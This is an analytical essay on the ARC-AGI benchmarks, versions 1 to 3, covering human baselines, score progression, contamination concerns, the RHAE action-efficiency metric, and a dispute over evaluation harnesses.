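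A model that scores 70% has beaten the average human test participant. Whether it has beaten a capable person who is trying hard is unknown, because participants attempted only about 33 test inputs each and there is no record of anyone attempting all 120 semi-private puzzles. The pay may also have lowered scores, since, according to the blog post, people who are paid $5 per solution and working against the clock do best by skipping the hard puzzles. The average is the right comparison for claims about typical people, while the panel figure shows only that someone can solve each puzzle.

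ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are clearly harder than ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for people too. *ARC-AGI-3* gives average solving times of about 30 seconds for the old puzzles and 5 minutes for the new ones, though the 2025 paper's own average for the new ones is 2.7 minutes. The leaderboard makes the new puzzles look slightly easier by listing human scores of 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2, but the 98%, unlike the 100%, was one person's actual score.

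### From 3% to 91% in twenty months

| Date | System | Set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | o3 preview, lower setting (estimate) | Semi-private | 4% | $200 |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | Private | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Semi-private | 54% | $31 |
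| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Semi-private | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Semi-private | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | Private | 91.25% | Contest limits |

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) credit much of the first year's progress to what they call refinement loops, in which software repeatedly corrects a candidate solution against the examples, as Greenblatt's software had done with GPT-4o. The start-up Poetiq used such a loop with Gemini 3 Pro and gained 23 percentage points at 38 times the cost. GPT-5.2 then came within about a point of that score at a sixteenth of the cost. According to the launch post, human participants had cost $17 per task, mostly in attendance fees, though the Foundation thought $2 to $5 was achievable.

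Entries in the offline contest scored below the commercial models for most of this period. Entrants in 2025 had about $50 of computing for 240 puzzles, and none of the 1,455 teams came near the 85% needed for the grand prize. The 2026 contest was the last to use these puzzles, and ARC Prize promised the grand prize to the top entry regardless of its score (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% on the private set. Chen came first, and all the winning systems are open source. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) calls Chen's award the first ARC-AGI grand prize.

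In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that the remaining gap in accuracy was mostly an engineering problem, but that closing the gap in efficiency needed "fundamental science and new ideas". Eleven months later, four teams had closed both gaps within the contest's limits. Faisal attributes the year's gains to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. Both are older than ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that efficiency on these puzzles was also an engineering problem rather than one that needed new ideas.

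A few of the remaining errors may come from ambiguous puzzles rather than faulty reasoning. Some puzzles are ambiguous on purpose, which is one reason for allowing two attempts, and others may be ambiguous by accident. For this reason, the blog post on the human baseline predicted that no system would ever score above 95%.

### Scores in product launches

During 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC-AGI results in documents released with new models. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July, it advertised a score of about 16% on ARC-AGI-2, then the highest of any commercial model. Companies like the test because its name suggests that it measures general intelligence and an outside body can confirm their scores.

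To verify a score, the Foundation itself runs the model on the semi-private set, so a company cannot choose its best run or quote a result on puzzles its engineers have studied. The press also reports unverified scores. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported 75% for Poetiq's software with GPT-5.2, "well beyond human level", but that score was on the public puzzles.

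Verification protects less well against leaks. To test a commercial model, the Foundation has to send the puzzles to the company's servers, which is why they are called semi-private, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page. Only offline entries are tested on puzzles that no outsider has seen, so Chen's 91.25% is better protected from leakage than any company's score. Neither test can detect whether a model was trained on thousands of puzzles resembling the hidden ones.

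### Reading the grid

A vertical line is obvious in a picture, but a language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits. In a 30-column grid, each cell of the line is then 30 digits away from the next. A model may therefore fail a puzzle because it misread the grid, even if it could have found the rule.

Mikel Bober-Irizar, a data scientist who has worked on ARC, found in late 2024 that language models did worse as grids got larger, while people were far less affected. This matters for ARC-AGI-2 because Chollet and colleagues write that the new puzzles generally have larger grids and more objects as well as more rules. When o3 dropped to 3%, nobody could say how much of the fall was due to the rules and how much to grid size. The launch post attributed the failures on puzzles with a key to models being unable to treat a shape as a symbol, but a model that had miscounted the holes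 in the shapes would also have failed.

Systems built to handle images support the doubt. *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!* (Keya Hu and colleagues, 2025), which received an honourable mention in the 2025 contest, treats each puzzle as the task of turning one image into another. Its vision network, which had no language training, solved about 60% of ARC-AGI-1. The ARChitects replaced their 2024 model, which wrote out grids one cell at a time, with one that takes account of both dimensions. They scored 16.5% on ARC-AGI-2, against 2.5% for the old system, but they also let the new model revise its own answers, so the gain can't all be attributed to its better grasp of space.

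*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) tried to separate errors in perceiving a puzzle from errors in finding its rule. First, a model described each picture in words without access to the others. Then a model looked for the rule using only those descriptions. Most of the failures were in perception. The models worked from images, and the puzzles were smaller and simpler than those in ARC-AGI-2, so the proportion may not hold for models that read the puzzles as digits.

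If perception was a large part of the difficulty, the low scores of early 2025 understated how well models could reason, and some of the climb to 85% came from reading grids better. That skill is useful, but Chollet didn't set out to measure it.

### The right answer for the wrong reason

Perception errors make a model look worse than it is, while shortcuts make it look better. Melanie Mitchell's group looked for both in a 2025 study, led by Claas Beger, that used ConceptARC, a set of easy puzzles grouped by concept. They asked models to state the rule in words as well as produce the output grid, then judged whether the stated rule expressed the idea the puzzle's author intended.

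With text input, the best reasoning models matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules relied on superficial patterns much more often than people's did. For example, a rule might refer to the digits that encode the colours, which could fit all the examples but would not occur to anyone looking at a picture. With image input, the models' accuracy fell steeply, but many of their stated rules were right and the errors came in applying them. Judging by accuracy alone therefore overrated the models on text and underrated them on images.

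The study's implications for ARC-AGI-2 are limited for two reasons. First, models can explain their answers inaccurately, so the rule a model states may not be the one it used. Second, a shortcut is more likely to fit every example by luck in an easy puzzle with one rule than in a hard puzzle with three. It would be worth repeating the study on the harder puzzles with a model that solves 85% of them, because the score alone doesn't show whether the model found the intended rules.

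### Practice on similar puzzles

The Foundation raised the most serious doubt about what a correct answer shows. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its software sent the grids as digits and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's own display uses those colours for 3 and 6. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data was well represented in what the model had learned.

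ARC puzzles must have been in the model's training data, because nobody would guess that 3 means green. But the colour code appears wherever people discuss the public puzzles, and knowing it doesn't reveal the answer to a hidden one.

Chollet and colleagues worry about a more general effect, which they call knowledge overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. In knowledge overfitting, the model solves new puzzles because it has learned from so many similar ones that few of the hidden puzzles are unfamiliar. The researchers believe this has happened with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they can't tell whether any company did it on purpose and don't know how many points it adds to scores.

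ARC-AGI-2 may have made the effect worse by matching the difficulty of the public and hidden sets. This fix makes scores comparable, but developers gain more from practising on the public set when it is more like the hidden one.

Teams in the open contest disclose such practice. The NVARC team from the chip maker NVIDIA won in 2025 by using large models beforehand to generate synthetic puzzles, then training a small model on them and adjusting it to each test puzzle. NVIDIA describes ARC-AGI-2 scores as widely seen as a proxy for learning "from almost nothing", which fits poorly with its own team's reliance on mass practice. Unlike Chollet's formula, the contest score doesn't penalise that practice.

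### Solvers that can do nothing else

Very small networks bring the opposite problem, since they have had little practice and have no general ability at all. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. That is less than a thousandth of the size of the model that Akyürek and colleagues used in 2024. It has never read a sentence. It works on a puzzle as follows:

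1. It takes in the puzzle, a first guess at the answer, and a block of numbers that serves as scratch paper.
2. It updates the scratch paper several times, each time looking at the puzzle, the current guess and what is already there.
3. It rewrites the guess using the scratch paper.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 16 times.

Training rewards the network for improving its guess at every round, so it learns to correct mistakes, and a small network used many times can perform as well as a much larger one used once. This network scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Mithil Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports similar scores, including 7% on ARC-AGI-2, for another small network trained from scratch. Vakde trained his network on the example pairs from both the training puzzles and the puzzles it would be tested on, with the test answers hidden.

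CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a new network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle, using only that puzzle, for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card. The training looks for the shortest description that reproduces the examples, on the theory that this description will contain the rule. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

These systems can only solve grid puzzles, so a score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 is not by itself evidence of generality. Any argument that a language model with the same score is general has to rely on its other abilities. ARC-AGI-2 was harder for such solvers at first, but not for long. Faisal reports that a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard in 2026. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is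 Pattern-Matching*, describe a program-search solver with no neural network that scores 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles for a few thousandths of a cent each. Its search isn't blind, because it starts from hand-written detectors for core knowledge, but the designers had tried to shut out this family of methods.

ARC fares somewhat better as a test of efficient learning. CompressARC learns each rule from a few examples without earlier training, which is close to intelligence as Chollet defines it, whereas a language model has been trained on much of the internet. Liao and Gu did build knowledge of the grids' symmetries into the network, which counts as a prior, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Still, ranking CompressARC above a model that scores four times as high would not contradict Chollet's 2019 paper, although the leaderboard would show the reverse.

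Chollet and colleagues gave prizes to two of the small networks and called CompressARC's generalisation remarkable. In response to concerns about special training, they argue that a model shows real but limited fluid intelligence if it can adapt to puzzles somewhat different from those it has seen, which earlier language models could not do. They accept that the format is becoming less useful as a test and propose to keep replacing it for as long as people can devise tasks that are easy for humans and hard for machines. Chollet thinks AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise such tasks.

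This is a reasonable policy for running a series of tests, but the Foundation's case then depends on how quickly developers overcome each new format and how much of that speed comes from preparing for it.

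## ARC-AGI-3 in 2026: games without instructions

In March 2026 the Foundation moved from grid puzzles to simple video games, partly to limit the mass practice that it believed had weakened the puzzles as a test. *ARC-AGI-3* adds as a second reason that a grid puzzle gives the solver all the information at the start, whereas in most real situations people have to look for it.

Greg Kamradt, the Foundation's president, argued in a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025 that well-known games such as Pokémon would not work as tests, because models had already read about them and nobody could separate what a model learned during play from what it remembered. The Foundation therefore set up its own studio and made 135 new games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public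 set should help less. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, matched the difficulty of its sets.

### How the games work

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes between turns. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, which the player must complete in order. The first is easy enough that random moves sometimes solve it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

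In a game called cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to recreate a pattern shown in the top-left corner. It calls on all four abilities that the Foundation wants to test:

- Exploration: the player presses keys to find out what they do.
- Modelling: the player works out that the bucket's position determines where the paint goes.
- Goal-setting: the player guesses that the pattern in the corner is the target.
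- Planning and execution: the player finds a sequence of turns and dips that produces the pattern, and corrects it if something goes wrong.

The first models to try the games failed mostly at working out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation reviewed 160 replays and the models' reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the rotation by its fourth action and the dipping by its sixth, but it never put the two together. Both models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted actions on the wrong rules. In another game, Opus won the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It took a version of this theory into the second level and never recovered. The replays are an advance on the earlier puzzles, where a correct grid did not show how the solver had found it.

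### Counting actions

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), depends on how many actions an agent needs. For each level the agent completes, the Foundation divides the human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result. Each level's weight is proportional to its number, so level three counts three times as much as level one. The final score is the average over all games.

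Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An agent completes the first level in 10 actions and the second in 20, then gets stuck. It earns 1 for the first level and (10/20)² = 0.25 for the second. The level weights, 1 through 5, add up to 15, so its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 15 = 10%, although it completed two of the five levels.

The Foundation squares the ratio because it considers a score of 50% too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. An agent that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent isn't penalized for thinking longer.

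RHAE is closer to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence than the percentage of puzzles solved is, because it gives a lower score to a player that needs more experience. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* describes intelligence as the rate at which a player converts information from the game into behaviour. But RHAE counts experience only from the first move, so earlier practice doesn't lower a model's score.

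The published scoring rules are inconsistent in two places. An agent can score above 100% on a level by beating the baseline. The text of the April 2026 paper caps the level score at 115%, but the paper's formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%. No game can score more than 100% overall, so the extra credit only makes up for weak levels, but the discrepancy can still change a game's score. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first, second and fourth of five levels, needs twice as many actions as the baseline on the third, and earns the maximum on the fifth. It scores 96% by the formula and 90% by the text. The paper also says that every game has at least six levels, but gives weights for five.

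To save money, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The Foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would score at most 4%. The effect on that level is indeed small, but an agent that is slow to understand a game also loses the chance to do well on later levels, which count for most of the score.

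### The human baseline

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that humans scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%. The paper, published a few weeks later, gave launch scores of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.40% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.20% for GPT-5.4 and 0.10% for Grok 4.20. Between the two publications, ARC Prize changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median one, which may explain the difference. According to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the old rule had let a single lucky run set the baseline.

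The human score of 100% again results from the rules. The Foundation had ten members of the public try each game and accepted a game only if at least two of them finished it. The baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't affect it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are the easier ones.

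The LessWrong user momom2 called the contrast between people and machines "basically p-hacking", because the metric guarantees people a high score, penalizes anything below it and hides anything above it. The metric does guarantee people a high score, and 48% would have been a less misleading headline figure for them than 100%. But the squaring did not create the gap, because an agent that completed every level in five times the baseline number of actions would still score 4%. A model that scored below 1% was failing to complete most of the levels.

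### From under 1% to 100%

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the spring, hardly better than the launch models. Scores then rose very quickly. The table shows results on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the same minimal software for every model. The provider adapter uses the memory features that a model's developer built for it.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
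| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

Astra finished the games, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter and at maximum reasoning effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 52% fewer actions per level on average. It kept notes in its own shorthand, with one short line recording the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player was carrying.

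The Foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win. The finding gives some support to momom2's complaint that the score is nearly all-or-nothing, and it makes counting actions less informative than the designers had hoped.

People are still much cheaper. Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the Foundation paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

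Scores in the offline contest also rose quickly. Tufa Labs won a 2025 preview contest with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions changed the screen and then explored as widely as it could. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs also won the 2026 contest, with 72.56%, and that the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

### The harness dispute

The difference between Astra's two scores is larger than most differences between models, and the Foundation had not expected it. The Foundation's original harness gave every model a short prompt and no tools, on the principle that a generally intelligent system should not need help designed for a particular test. As evidence, it cited a harness built at Duke University that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game. The Foundation concluded that hand-made harnesses do not carry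 over to new games, and that neither perception nor the format in which models received the games was limiting their performance.

OpenAI disputed the second conclusion in July. Its engineers noticed that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and its brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the history held about 40 frames at most, and some levels take people 50 actions.

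OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the harder semi-private games. If Sol's semi-private score had risen in the same proportion as its public one, it would have reached about 22%, still below Opus 5's. Even that comparison might be unfair to OpenAI, because OpenAI and the Foundation disagreed about whether the Foundation had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already had.

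Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but said general settings are fair if they were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. Companies would then test their models under different conditions, which he considered acceptable as long as they report the settings and the cost.

The Foundation now publishes both results, and its tests of Astra support OpenAI's claim. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7%, and every run cost less. Memory therefore mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Duke result had suggested the same, since that harness worked by letting the model search its own history with code.

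The adapter is better for comparing models with people, because human players remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier. A person who forgot it after every move would probably do badly too. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies, because everyone gets the same software. The Foundation still believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with the standard harness.

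Models reportedly score much higher with harnesses built specially for the games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan their moves. The team reran games with poor scores on a stronger model and kept the better result. Another harness, Tycho, reached 100% on the public games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which does not verify its entries. NVIDIA (2026) says its own agent system raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%.

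These systems show how much good software can improve an unchanged model's performance, and their method resembles how a scientist would investigate an unknown device. But they are weak evidence of performance on new games, because their builders could study the public ones. To show this, the Foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### Whether the scores predict anything else

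Before it scored 7.8%, Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for decades. It had also finished Pokémon FireRed and beaten a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after Sol's training data ended. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* calls the score scandalous for such a capable model. The harness explains part of the contrast, but even with its memory restored, Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

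The Foundation's explanation for such results is that models reason well where they have plenty of background knowledge and a way to check their answers, as in mathematics and programming, while people can reason about things they know little about. Sol's record fits this explanation, which also implies that a low ARC-AGI-3 score was a poor guide to what Sol could do in the fields where people most wanted to use it.

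The Foundation has nonetheless claimed that the games make the same demands as real work, and that agents facing unfamiliar software will often fail in exactly the ways the replays show. This is plausible, but the Foundation has offered no comparison of failures in the games with failures in real work. Programmers were already relying on the leading models as coding agents when those models scored below 1% on the games, as the Foundation acknowledges in its paper.

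There is little evidence that ARC-AGI-3 scores predict performance on other tasks. Dhar and colleagues found that scores on the earlier versions were poor predictors of results in coding and question answering, and a handful of leading models is too few to establish a correlation for ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5.2, which leads on the standard harness, is also capable in other areas. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models solved two open problems in black hole physics. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, although OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economic work.

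The Foundation's strongest claim about prediction is that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time that "pinpointed" the arrival of reasoning models (ARC Prize, 2025). Scores did stay low while language models grew enormously, then jumped with o3. The jump was unusually clear confirmation that something important had happened, but other tests had shown the change earlier. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems in a demanding school mathematics contest, against 12% for GPT-4o. The preview version of o1 scored 18% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as the Kaggle winner from 2020.

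Some safety researchers took o3's result as a sign of rapid progress. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, added a note to the January 2025 edition calling the result a breakthrough on a test that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. Greenblatt was less surprised. In June 2024 he had estimated a 70% chance that a small team with $10 million of computing could get GPT-4o to outscore typical online workers on the test within a year.

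### Shorter lives and a fourth version

ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before o3 passed 85%, ARC-AGI-2 lasted 13 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months. Much of this shortening probably reflects rapidly accelerating progress, but the three periods aren't quite comparable. Few companies paid attention to the first version until 2024, whereas every leading developer was watching the third from its release. The five-month figure also depends on a result obtained with the adapter, since no model has yet passed 85% with the standard harness.

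The Foundation calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is AGI. It notes that the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Yet the paper says the official leaderboard should help the public sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence, and a reader who sees 100% there could easily conclude, wrongly, that a model has reached that level.

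According to Faisal, the organisers now think the same abilities are behind success in ARC-AGI-3 and the year's great proofs, including Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude. Sol doesn't fit this view well, because it solved a famous problem but did badly at the games.

ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. The Foundation intends it to measure the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Such tasks will be harder to score than games with a definite ending, because someone has to judge whether an idea is both new and good. The human baseline may be a bigger problem. The first three versions were persuasive because ordinary people found them easy, but most ordinary people would struggle to invent something original in a 90-minute session.
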